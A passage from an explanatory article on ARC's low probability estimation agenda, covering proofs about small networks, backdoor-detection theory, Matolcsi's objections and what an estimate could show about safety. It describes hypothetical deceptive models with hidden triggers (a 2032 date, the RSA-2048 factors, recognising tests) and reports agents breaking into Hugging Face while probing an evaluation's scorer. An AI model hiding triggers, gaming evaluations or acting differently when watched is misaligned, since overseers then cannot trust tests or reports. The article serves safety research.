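But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the 16 neurons to those in its own design. ARC also had no way to deal with its approximation errors, so the partial explanation gave no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. In the online discussion of *AlgZoo*, one reader extended the analysis by describing how the activations encode the positions of the two largest numbers. Someone replied by asking whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. The reader answered that the network reduces to a linear calculation once you know which neurons are active at each step, but wasn't sure that this met the requirement.

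ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough", although the network is far smaller than any language model and its task is easy for language models. The failure shows how little existing methods can explain, but it doesn't test ARC's main proposal. ARC ultimately wants an algorithm to find the explanation, and it describes this analysis as a warm-up that uses fairly traditional interpretability.

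### Proofs about small networks

Other researchers have tried to prove facts about small trained networks instead of estimating them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues proved lower limits on the accuracy of one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of K numbers. Running a network on every input would prove its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are about 17 million inputs. The researchers used their understanding of the network to find shorter proofs.

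*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed limit on the network's performance. A more faithful explanation should give a tighter limit with less computation, so the quality of the proof also tests the explanation. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes proofs shorter.

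The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call compounding structureless errors. Every approximation leaves small errors with no visible pattern, and a proof must assume that they all add up in the worst direction. With 10,000 leftover terms of ±0.001, a proof must allow for a total error of 10, even though the true total is probably close to 0.1. The researchers suggest relaxing the worst-case guarantee to a heuristic one for typical cases. The presumption of independence does this, and here it would give an error of about 0.1. But it would fail if training had given the terms the same sign, so the estimator would still need an explanation that shows when this has happened.

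*Evaluating Explanations* lists later work on compact proofs by Wu and others in 2024 and Jaburi and others in 2025. By January 2026, researchers had tried to explain networks that do modular addition and other group operations, but ARC still thought the field was far from fully understanding networks like those in *AlgZoo*.

### Separating structure from randomness

One of ARC's ideas is for π to describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights could have been randomly drawn. For example, a layer that connects 256 neurons to 256 others has a matrix of 65,536 weights. Suppose training has added a pattern to random weights, and each entry in the pattern is the product of one number for its row and one number for its column. π could describe this pattern with 512 numbers, and the estimator could treat everything else about the weights as random.

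ARC has made some progress on a problem of this kind, estimating how often all the neurons in a single ReLU layer output zero at once. It has an algorithm that competes with sampling when all the weights are independent random draws. It also believes it can handle most cases where the neurons' weights tend to point in one shared direction. It has no solution for more general correlations between the weights.

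Neyman proposes a more general approach based on compression. He calls a program efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can quickly rebuild it and then run it. ARC would first need an estimator that works without an explanation on every network that isn't efficiently compressible. For an efficiently compressible network, the explanation π would be the compressed version, and the estimator would analyze that instead of the original.

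We have reason to expect compression to help. If an estimator fails on only one network in 2¹⁰⁰, we could list all the failures in order and identify each by its position in the list. This takes about 100 fewer bits than writing out the network's weights, so every network on which the estimator fails has an unusually short description. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), Winer notes that the same is true of networks with any strange property.

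But rebuilding a network from its position in the list would mean testing an astronomical number of other networks, so this is not an efficient compression. ARC hasn't proved the stronger claim it needs, that the networks on which its estimator fails have short descriptions from which they can be rebuilt quickly.

Winer uses AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, to illustrate the difficulty. A short program containing the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all its weights. But running this program takes as long as training AlphaZero did, so it isn't much use as an explanation. Winer suggests that π could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

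ARC also knows of a case where the simple version of the proposal fails. A network could begin by applying a hard-to-reverse function, such as SHA-256, to its stored weights and then use the results as its real weights. The results could have a lot of structure even if the stored weights looked completely random. ARC thinks π might then have to compress the results instead of the stored weights.

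Recurrent networks would be a demanding test of these ideas. Unlike an MLP, where each layer has its own weights, a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, and with enough steps it can carry out any computation. Neyman expects interesting structure to arise by chance far more often in random recurrent networks than in random MLPs, which makes their average output much harder to estimate. He thinks solving this problem might be major progress toward handling every kind of network. ARC has not published a method for random transformers either, although language models are transformers. In 2025 Neyman suggested random transformers as a possible shorter-term project, and Winer has since proposed giving the problem to academics.

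### Why ARC wants to follow training

A network may have structure that is impossible to find by studying its finished weights. This concern is behind Winer's argument about programs scrambled by a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. Suppose one program calculates (x + 1)² and another of the same size calculates x² + 2x + 1, so they always give the same answer. After obfuscation, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could tell which program they had, even with the full code.

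ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) turns this concern into a theorem about detection. An attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, while leaving the function the same almost everywhere else. A defender then receives an input and a function, which the attacker may have changed, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick the input where a change would be hardest to notice.

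If the defender has unlimited computing power, they can succeed for exactly the kinds of functions that can be learned from examples. The defender can run the suspect function on ordinary inputs, train a new function to imitate it, and compare the two on the suspicious input. The training inputs will almost certainly not include the trigger, so if the suspicious input contains it, the two functions will probably disagree.

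With limited computing power, defense is easier than learning for some kinds of functions. If secure obfuscation exists, though, defense is impossible for functions complex enough to allow it. Large neural networks can represent such functions, so no efficient method would detect triggers in every possible network. However, the proof relies on an attacker who deliberately hides the change. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces weights this hard to analyze, so a method could still work on most trained networks.

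ARC wants a method that doesn't rely on this, so it plans to record structure as training creates it. In Winer's proposal, the explaining algorithm adds each fact to π when the model learns it. If the model later made a harmful plan using a scientific discovery unknown to humans, π would also contain that discovery, and the estimated probability of catastrophe could account for it. Neyman says it is unclear whether an explaining algorithm would always have enough time to find the structure that training finds, but he considers the idea promising enough to explore.

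### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed the plan was viable. In 2025 he published a series of posts about the plan's obstacles, with ARC's support. His main objection to the search for explanations is that some facts can't have an explanation inside the network, and ARC has to decide which ones.

Matolcsi's example is the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which π has to include as a brute fact because the weights contain no deeper reason for it. But if π can include any fact that fits the training data, it could also include the claim that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. π would then be useless for detecting a deceptive model, whose good behavior in training has a different cause. Matolcsi didn't see how a formal rule could separate harmless brute facts from those that hide deception.

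An algorithm could also waste computation by explaining too much. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm looking for the best explanation of these facts might search for Newton's theory. This could take far more computation than training the model, and the algorithm might run out of time before it reached anything relevant to safety. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing this computation "capacity allocation", and he thought ARC had no solution to it.

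Models also rely on things outside themselves. If a model solves problems with a Python interpreter, a full explanation of its success includes why Python works. If it asks people for help, the explanation includes facts about people. We usually explain what people do by their goals. For example, a shop has food because its employees are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. But this kind of explanation is dangerous for an AI that guards a diamond, because "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" is true whether it protects the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

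He also points out that companies often build new models by further training an old one. If nobody recorded the structure during the original training, ARC might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a version of the allocation problem. A language model learns which facts to memorize and which to derive from general principles because that lowers the loss, without anyone specifying which are which. A suitable loss function for explanations might similarly lead them to treat a fact as basic only when the model does. The response was that training has to account only for what improves the model's performance. An explanation would also have to account for hidden scheming, even when describing it didn't improve performance or make the explanation simpler.

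An ARC researcher initially suggested that heuristic explanations of neural networks would be valuable even without the rest of the plan. After more discussion, the researcher agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use in AI safety would have to deal with facts learned from real data, but preferred to develop a theory of explanations first.

Christiano gave a fuller answer after returning to ARC in 2026. ARC no longer plans to treat facts about pure computation as brute facts. For example, losing a queen in chess makes a particular model less likely to beat a particular opponent. ARC once imagined accepting such a fact, but now wants to deduce it from the rules of chess and the players' programs, more accurately than it could by playing out games. Only facts about the outside world, such as who Barack Obama is, would come from data.

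According to Christiano, this also removes the need to decide which computational facts should be explained. π would describe all the structure that training created, and could be about as large as the model. It would leave out unstructured details, which the estimator would compute if it had enough time. He argues that "this model always behaves well" would not count as a basic fact about the data, because stating it precisely takes about as much information as describing the whole model, while stating the link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very little information. A separate system would learn how tools such as Python behave by predicting their results.

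This draws the line much more clearly than ARC did in 2025, but it also makes the task larger, because ARC now has to explain everything that training put into the model. Christiano acknowledges that the change moves the difficulty to an earlier step, and that separating facts about the world from facts about the model still takes real work, which ARC has put off until it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi said he was no longer involved enough to respond in detail.

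Matolcsi also doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four, there is a square table of 1s and −1s with that many rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

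### Is explaining a network about as easy as training it?

Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand "a single non-trivial problem" that involves finding structure and using it in an estimate. He says that good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

Christiano bases his hopes partly on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand. Training now finds much more complicated patterns automatically, and he hopes a similar automatic search can explain them, though he puts the chance of success below 50%. The history is better evidence that explanations exist than that they are easy to find, since people have sometimes taken far longer to explain a pattern than to notice it.

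The results from *AlgZoo* are not encouraging either. ARC's researchers failed to explain a 432-weight network after substantial effort, even though training one takes very little computation. But they worked largely by hand, while the bet is about an automatic search that runs alongside training. ARC has not yet demonstrated such a search. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

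## Could it capture choices that depend on how a model reads its context?

In principle it could, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this on a language model. Hilton illustrates the problem with a model that internally estimates the current year from every input, for example from the dates on news articles. The model does exactly what its developers want if its estimate is earlier than 2032, but something completely different if its estimate is 2032.

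Testers could give the model articles with altered dates, but a capable model might detect the test from other details that don't match the dates. Hilton hopes a method based on the model's internals could find the branch that depends on the year, so that engineers could remove it.

### The reading and the choice

Let z stand for the model's reading of its context, such as "the year is 2032 or later". The probability of harm is a sum over all possible readings:

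P(harm) = Σ P(z) × P(harm | z).

P(z) is the probability, under the input distribution D, that the model arrives at reading z. P(harm | z) is the probability that it makes a harmful choice given that reading. Suppose that on one input in a million the model concludes the year is 2032, and that it then acts harmfully half the time. If it never acts harmfully otherwise, P(harm) is 10⁻⁶ × 0.5, or one in two million.

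To calculate P(z), an estimator needs facts about the world, such as how often inputs contain certain clues and which clues occur together. It also needs an account of how the network turns those clues into a conclusion. ARC wants to learn the facts about the world from data and deduce the rest from the network's structure. In a simple case Winer gives, where the inputs come from a Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean, the estimator can estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the network's average output for that Gaussian. This is more accurate than running the network on the same samples and averaging the results. But Winer acknowledges that ARC has spent very little time on real-world data.

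Matolcsi gives an example of what could go wrong with real data. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability 8 × 10⁻¹². But suppose a tenth of the unkind prompts are also untrue, and a tenth of those are also unnecessary. The probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶, 250,000 times higher. A sample of 10,000 prompts would still probably contain none with all three properties, and an estimator can't find the correlation in the weights unless the model has learned it.

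P(harm | z) depends mainly on the weights, but it concerns behavior that perhaps nobody has observed. It is also the more important number when conditions change. In 2026 the model might almost never conclude that the year is 2032, and in 2032 it would nearly always conclude this, but P(harm | z) could stay the same. Someone in Hilton's audience asked whether the real goal was therefore to find the dangerous feature rather than calculate a probability. Hilton replied that he wants the estimation problem to motivate algorithms that search a model's structure for such possibilities, so that engineers can eliminate them.

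The formula doesn't help with that search, because it holds for any way of dividing inputs into groups, including by language or length. It becomes useful only once a person or an algorithm has found a division that separates harmful behavior from ordinary behavior.

### A switch that low-order cumulants barely register

A made-up example shows how easily an estimator could miss the right division. Suppose a network does harm whenever a certain internal signal is above 8. On ordinary inputs, the signal is a standard Gaussian, which is above 8 with a probability of only 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. But one input in a million contains a trigger that adds 10 to the signal. On those inputs, the signal is above 8 about 97.7% of the time. The true probability of harm is therefore

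10⁻⁶ × 0.977 + 0.999999 × 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in a million.

Now suppose an estimator has the signal's exact mean and variance and treats the signal as Gaussian. The trigger raises the mean from 0 to 0.00001 and the variance from 1 to 1.0001. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 8 with probability about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. This estimate is more than a billion times too low, and almost the same as it would be without the trigger.

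Higher-order cumulants contain more information about the trigger. From the third onward, they would all be zero without it. With it, the k-th cumulant is about 10ᵏ⁻⁶, so the third is 0.001, the fourth is 0.01, and only the sixth reaches 1. Using them to correct the Gaussian estimate gives these results:

| What the estimator uses | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
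| Cumulants up to the fourth | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Cumulants up to the eighth | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The trigger's frequency and effect | 9.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

Even with eight orders of cumulants, which would be far too many to track in a wide layer, the estimate is nearly 50,000 times too low. If the explanation π describes the switch, the estimator needs only two numbers to get the right answer, but the switch is difficult to find.

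An algorithm that looks for the best overall description of a network's activations might miss a feature that is very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical behavior. Xu warns that a feature representing lethality could be like this. In the example, a Gaussian that ignores the trigger fits the signal only about 0.00005 bits per input worse than the true distribution does, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Xu considers it a major open question how to define a measure of fit that gives such features enough weight.

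### Looking for the switch

A switch should be easier to find if it depends on several features that are individually common. To help the search, Hilton suggests randomizing whatever testers don't know. For example, testers can't write a convincing article from 2032 because they don't know who will be president, but they can leave blanks for the president's name and other details and fill them in at random. Some combination of details might then lead the model to treat the article as real.

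If three neurons each checked one detail, the estimator could treat them like ARC's three independent conditions. It could estimate the probability that all three checks would pass at once, even though nobody had produced a convincing article.

In the Alignment Research Center's version of adversarial training, an automated attacker would choose the distribution. Matolcsi doubts that such an attacker is feasible, because it would have to describe a complicated distribution in which every sample looked realistic. It would also have to predict that the model might misbehave somewhere in that distribution, without being able to identify a single input where it would.

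Someone in Hilton's audience raised a similar concern. They said that humans turned out to like ice cream, but nobody could have predicted that it would have to be frozen, and asked how testers could think of an equally arbitrary trigger. Hilton answered that any kind of adversarial training requires testers to come up with plausible situations. His method makes this easier because testers need only a distribution that includes the trigger, not the trigger itself. But the distribution still has to include it, so if the next president's name isn't on the list, for example, no random article will contain that name.

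A good estimator could guide the attacker toward the right distribution, but a crude one would help little. In the example with the internal signal, making the trigger ten times more common raises the true probability of harm tenfold but raises the estimate based on the mean and variance by only 3%. That would be enough to guide an attacker if the estimate had no other errors, but a real estimator's errors could easily hide it.

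### Readings that take several steps

A capable model could work out the year from prices, technology and people's jobs, and compare these clues with one another. An estimator that works through the network one layer at a time can fail to account for such comparisons. In one of Xu's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the input and the answer. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. But if the function is too complicated for the estimator to relate the answer to the input, it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates that the network outputs 1 only half the time.

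Hilton's model makes the same kind of comparison when it checks whether documents are consistent. An estimator that didn't account for why two genuine documents agree would predict that the model finds contradictions that aren't there, and its estimate of P(z) could be completely wrong.

Xu explains that the obvious remedy, describing all the layers together, leads to a dilemma. If the description includes only combinations of activations that real inputs can produce, it can give a catastrophe a positive probability only if some input causes one. Deciding whether such an input exists can be as hard as finding one, which ARC wants to avoid. If the description also includes impossible combinations, the estimator may predict that consistency checks will fail when they never do. Xu suggests tracking only high-level properties of the activations, such as averages of their products, without requiring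 that any real distribution have exactly those properties. The estimator would also have to detect when two parts of a network calculate the same thing.

### Triggers that nobody can produce yet

Some triggers are easy for a model to recognize but practically impossible for testers to create. Matolcsi recalls Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The model behaves well until someone shows it the two primes, and then it tries to seize power. Checking a pair of primes takes one multiplication, but nobody is known to have found the correct pair. Once computers are powerful enough to find it, the model will see the primes and try to seize power.

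If testers filled in two random 1,024-bit numbers, the chance of getting the right pair would be about 10⁻⁶¹⁶. Even a perfect estimator would give a negligible risk, and Matolcsi argues that training against such a small number would have no useful effect. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher said that small estimates being "lost in the noise" was one of the objections they found most serious.

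Hilton's talk gives a partial answer. Testers might be able to specify a distribution they can't draw from, such as "all inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros". For the RSA model, they could specify "all inputs that contain two primes whose product is RSA-2048". The estimator wouldn't need the primes. If it detected that the model's check was the same multiplication as in the description, it could infer that the check would succeed. However, testers would first need some reason to ask about RSA-2048. Matolcsi writes that ARC agrees that handling such triggers in general requires a more sophisticated method, but he thinks nobody has proposed one.

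The RSA model's weights contain the check and whatever behavior follows, so a good enough explanation could reveal that P(harm | z) is high. But the weights don't determine when someone will factor the number, so they can't provide a useful value for P(z) in future use.

Xu discusses another trigger whose probability is hard to compute, a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables. Each clue involves three variables and rules out one of their eight possible combinations. The model acts catastrophically if its input is a solution. With 100 variables and 500 clues, treating the clues as independent gives a probability of (7/8)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹, that a random input is a solution. This is the exact average over randomly generated puzzles, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute the probability accurately for every particular puzzle.

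Xu argues that the average is a reasonable estimate if the puzzle is random. If training has selected a puzzle with unusually many solutions, the estimate could be far too low. But in that case the training process must have contained some information that favored such puzzles, and an algorithm that followed training could record it. ARC relies on the same idea to handle weights that obfuscation has made impossible to analyze. Following training would not help with the RSA model's P(z), because training doesn't need to find the primes to create a model that can recognize them.

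### Harm that takes many steps

Many of ARC's examples involve a network that runs once and produces one output. A language model instead runs once for each token it writes, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next run. It may also run Python code or search the web and read the results. When an audience member objected that real threats would probably involve long interactions, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle all of this, including the Python code, and called the task "scarily ambitious".

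Steps of a harmful plan that look independent may all result from how the model reads its context. If a model takes every step whenever it reads its context in a certain way, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate that is far too low. An estimator therefore has to track that reading throughout the conversation, even if the model never states it.

Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from an English dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least a hundred words ending with "I want to kill you". He thinks no method could reliably estimate this, because a response could arrive at those words in so many unlikely ways. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. If ChatGPT can search the web, the probability also depends on what it would find there.

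A commenter on Xu's proposals raised a related objection about models that reason in words before they answer. When a model chooses the token with the highest score, a tiny change in the scores can change that token and everything after it. An estimator that goes layer by layer would also have to repeat its work for every token, so a thousand tokens from a network with a hundred layers would take 100,000 steps. Xu thought the gap between one run and a long chain of reasoning was probably not that large, because an estimator would have to handle a capable model's abstract concepts even for one run, and a chain of reasoning would need something similar. He also pointed out that models don't get worse as their reasoning gets longer, so something must be keeping the reasoning stable, and an estimator could try to capture that.

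Xu's argument is more convincing for deliberate plans than for Matolcsi's question. A model pursuing a goal can word its reasoning in many ways and still take the same action, so an estimator could ignore most of the wording. In Matolcsi's question, no similar goal guides ChatGPT toward ending a random story with one particular strange sentence.

### Models that recognize tests

A deceptive model might base its behavior on whether its input appears to come from a test. Such a model is harder to investigate than one whose behavior changes in a certain year, because any input that testers create actually does come from a test, and any sign of this could lead the model to behave well.

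Recent evidence suggests that models act on the knowledge that they are in an evaluation, though not always by behaving better. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Researchers disagree about how reliably models can tell tests from real use. Christiano wrote in 2026 that AI systems are already fully aware when they are in an evaluation. A developer who builds alignment tests full time argued the same year that the best models are not very good at this, and that people sometimes mistake less consistent behavior for test recognition.

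Xu argues that an estimator could detect a deceptive model without knowing exactly how often the model mistakes a test for real use. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model almost never takes one by accident, while a deceptive model sometimes takes one on purpose. If the true probabilities were 10⁻⁴⁰ for the harmless model and 10⁻¹² for the deceptive one, even estimates that were wrong by a factor of a million could distinguish them. But this works only if the estimate reflects the deceptive behavior. In the example with the internal signal, the estimate based on the mean and variance was practically the same with and without the trigger.

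Engineers could also estimate the probability of harm for the context a model is actually in, so they wouldn't have to predict which contexts will occur. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano explains this idea using a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. When the program stopped trying, its estimated chance of winning would fall, even though the estimator would never report that it had stopped, because a good explanation includes the ways in which trying leads to winning. Similarly, engineers could estimate the probability that an investigation of the current situation would find something horribly wrong. Christiano expects this probability to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

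This would fail if the model could hide its actions from investigators. Christiano suggests asking what a large investigation would find if it began after someone had shut down all the AI systems, but he says even this is "far from bulletproof". The estimate would also have to be ready before the model acted and accurate in that particular context, which ARC's standard doesn't guarantee.

### Matolcsi's case against low probability estimation

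Matolcsi's biggest worry is that good low probability estimation may be impossible, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. When he wrote in 2025, he knew only of Wu and Hilton's experiments, in which importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and a mathematical result for a very simple case. The evidence has improved since then, because cumulant propagation has beaten sampling on some random networks. But it is still far from answering the ChatGPT question, which he considers typical of what a useful method would have to answer. The Alignment Research Center takes his criticism seriously enough to recommend his posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

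ARC's usual reply was that the estimates only have to account for what the model has learned, and don't have to be precise. If a model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, for example, the estimator should use that correlation, but otherwise it can ignore it. Matolcsi agrees that this is reasonable, but concludes that the method would then do little to predict ordinary misbehavior, because a model usually has no information about how often something will make it behave strangely.

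He also says that he never understood what ARC meant by "what the model knows", though he tried hard to while he was there. If it means the patterns that training has built into the weights, he can't say what those patterns imply about the probability that ChatGPT writes "I want to kill you". If it means a probability that a scheming model calculates for itself, such as the chance that its signal to act will appear, then learning that number would be very useful. But he sees this as the same problem as finding out any other belief that a model is hiding. The information is in the particular run where the model makes its plan, so he doesn't see how following a distribution of inputs through the network would help.

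Most of ARC's replies in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* are about finding explanations, which Matolcsi covers in another post, but some apply here too. Christiano's 2026 comment gives "what the model knows" a clearer meaning. ARC would learn every fact about the environment that helps to predict the model's loss, which he expects to include at least everything the model could have learned from it. For very specific questions, he also allows extra explanation, about n bits for a question that takes n bits to state. The comment doesn't show that anyone can achieve this goal.

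The ARC researcher who was concerned about small estimates considers low probability estimation mainly a way to test and refine ARC's plans, which could change. When discussing his own proposals, Xu agreed that everything was unlikely to work out as hoped. Despite his criticisms, Matolcsi thinks training models against a rough estimate of catastrophe could be useful in practice, and that researchers could explore this with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind.

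His objections are strongest when the goal is an accurate value of P(harm) in real use, since that depends on facts about the world that both the model and the estimator may lack. They are weaker when the goal is to find a reading of the context that would make the model dangerous, because the weights must contain that information, although an efficient algorithm may not be able to extract it.

### What researchers have tested

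Published experiments on capable models have relied on sampling, and some, such as those of Angell and colleagues, cover complete responses. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activations to guide the sampling. Their method starts many responses, pauses them partway, and devotes more of its remaining runs to those that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They report that it gives more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, for both small models and large modern ones.

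Researchers can also apply such methods without access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to define a distribution of prompts, and then focuses testing on prompts that produce increasingly severe behavior. The researchers tested ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of severe resource consumption with as few as 200 runs. These probabilities apply only to the distribution they constructed, which may differ greatly from real use.

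Both methods need some sign that a response or prompt is getting closer to the rare event. Resource consumption provides one, because a response can use slightly more or much more than usual. A model that behaves perfectly until every part of a trigger is present might give no such sign, and then neither method could guide its sampling toward the event.

No published experiment appears to have estimated the probability of a harmful choice that depends on how a capable model reads its context. A modest first test would be to train a small network with a planted trigger, record its structure during training, and see whether the estimated probability of harm rises as the network learns to respond to the trigger.

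## What would such an estimate prove about a model's safety?

Strictly speaking, such an estimate would prove nothing about a model's safety, but it could be valuable evidence. Suppose ARC's estimator works and gives a new model a 10⁻¹² probability of catastrophe. The developer might include this figure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Reviewers would want to know how wrong the figure could be, and whether it covers the inputs the model will receive and the harms it could do. No published safety case appears to have used an estimate of this kind.

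### An estimate is not an upper limit

A formal proof that the probability is below 10⁻¹² would settle the question permanently for that model, input distribution and detector. A statistical confidence limit is weaker, but it has a known error rate. By the 3/n rule, three million independent tests with no detected catastrophe give an upper limit of one in a million. Testers who use this rule will set the limit too low no more than 5% of the time, regardless of the network's internals.

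A heuristic estimate has neither advantage. A new argument can raise it. For example, the estimate for ARC's three one-in-a-million conditions would rise if someone discovered that they had a common cause.

ARC accepts this because it considers proofs about large networks unworkable. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to allow for every possible interaction between parts of a network, even those irrelevant to the behavior in question. For example, researchers found a curve-detecting neuron in an image-recognition network that passes its signal to a later curve-detecting neuron. To prove anything about the later neuron, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In a heuristic explanation, they could presume that no neuron does so until someone points one out. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching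 thoroughly for structure, without accounting for every structure that could exist.

Heuristic estimates can be more accurate than proven limits. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of a small transformer that Gross and colleagues had trained to find the largest of several numbers. According to ARC, the explanation's estimates of the model's accuracy were much closer to the true value than the proven lower limits were. But unlike a proven lower limit, a heuristic estimate can overstate the model's accuracy.

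Suppose tests that found no catastrophic behavior have convinced reviewers that the probability of catastrophe is at most one in a million, and the estimator returns 10⁻¹². If the reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the explanation has missed a trigger that causes catastrophe on one input in a million, they should put the probability of catastrophe at about 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸. That is 10,000 times the estimate, and it would be almost the same if the estimator had returned 10⁻¹⁵. To justify a figure of 10⁻⁹, the reviewers would have to be 99.9% sure that the explanation had missed no such trigger.

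Researchers could try to build confidence in the estimator by planting triggers in many networks and checking whether it detects them. By the 3/n rule, the estimator would have to detect about 3,000 planted triggers without a miss to show that it misses at most one in a thousand. This would still be sampling, but of networks instead of inputs, and the result would apply only to triggers like the planted ones.

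### Measuring how complete an explanation is

ARC proposes testing for missing structure with surprise accounting, the method it used on its 10-weight network. The full calculation adds the surprise of the explanation to the surprise that remains in the network's behavior once we know the explanation.

ARC demonstrates this on a logic circuit with eight input bits. Its two halves read the same bits, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise.

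The first clue is the final OR gate, which outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one bit, but it reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. Next, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. Together, these patterns make the two halves always give opposite outputs, so one of them is always TRUE.

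| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise remaining | Total | Estimated chance of FALSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 25% |
| Pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 22% |
| Pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0% |

If FALSE were the catastrophic output, someone who stopped at the third row would estimate a 22% chance of catastrophe, when the true chance is zero. The total of 107 bits is a sign that the explanation is missing something. ARC made the circuit by choosing one half at random, making the other half its opposite and joining them with an OR gate. This involved 23 two-way choices. The last explanation accounts for exactly 23 bits, so we have no reason to expect a better one.

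The totals depend on what else we think the circuit could have been. Noticing an OR gate adds one bit if AND and OR are the only options, but three bits if there are eight equally likely kinds of gate. ARC has not found a principled way to choose the set of alternatives, which is one obstacle to formalizing the method.

The method is also harder to apply to catastrophes. ARC knew that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but nobody knows in advance that a model never does harm. A commenter raised this in the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, and the reply was to start with a claim that sampling can support, such as "the model does this less than once in a million inputs". ARC would look for the best explanation of that claim and use the explanation to estimate the actual probability. In the circuit example, the 23-bit explanation is probably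 also the best explanation of why the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time, and it shows that the output is always TRUE.

This could easily miss a trigger that appears in one input in a billion. The claim "less than once in a million" is true with or without the trigger, so describing the trigger would lengthen the explanation without making the claim less surprising. The explanation with the lowest total would therefore leave it out. The reply also suggested starting with an explanation of the model's training loss and then adjusting it to focus on rare outputs. It mentioned that ARC was considering measures other than surprise accounting for this purpose.

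### The inputs a model will receive

Every estimate depends on an input distribution D, but developers have only samples of what people ask a chatbot. In ARC's overview of its research, Winer proposes a way to learn D from these samples while still analyzing the model mechanistically. The estimator would start with a broad family of possible distributions, such as those that a generative network with unknown weights could produce from random noise, and then use the samples to work out which are plausible.

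Rare inputs are hard to handle this way. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one in a hundred million prompts, a log of ten million probably won't contain any. The estimate of how often such prompts occur would then depend almost entirely on the assumed family of distributions.

Developers could avoid the problem by defining D as the output of a specific generative network. If the detector is also a network, the probability of catastrophe is then a precisely defined mathematical quantity. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher considered this option but did not find it compelling. Another participant objected that the difficulty would remain, because the generative network also has to learn from real data, and the estimator would have to account for what that network had learned.

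Even a perfect estimate for today's inputs can become much too low when the inputs change. If no input becomes more than k times likelier, the probability of catastrophe can grow by at most a factor of k:

new probability ≤ k × old probability.

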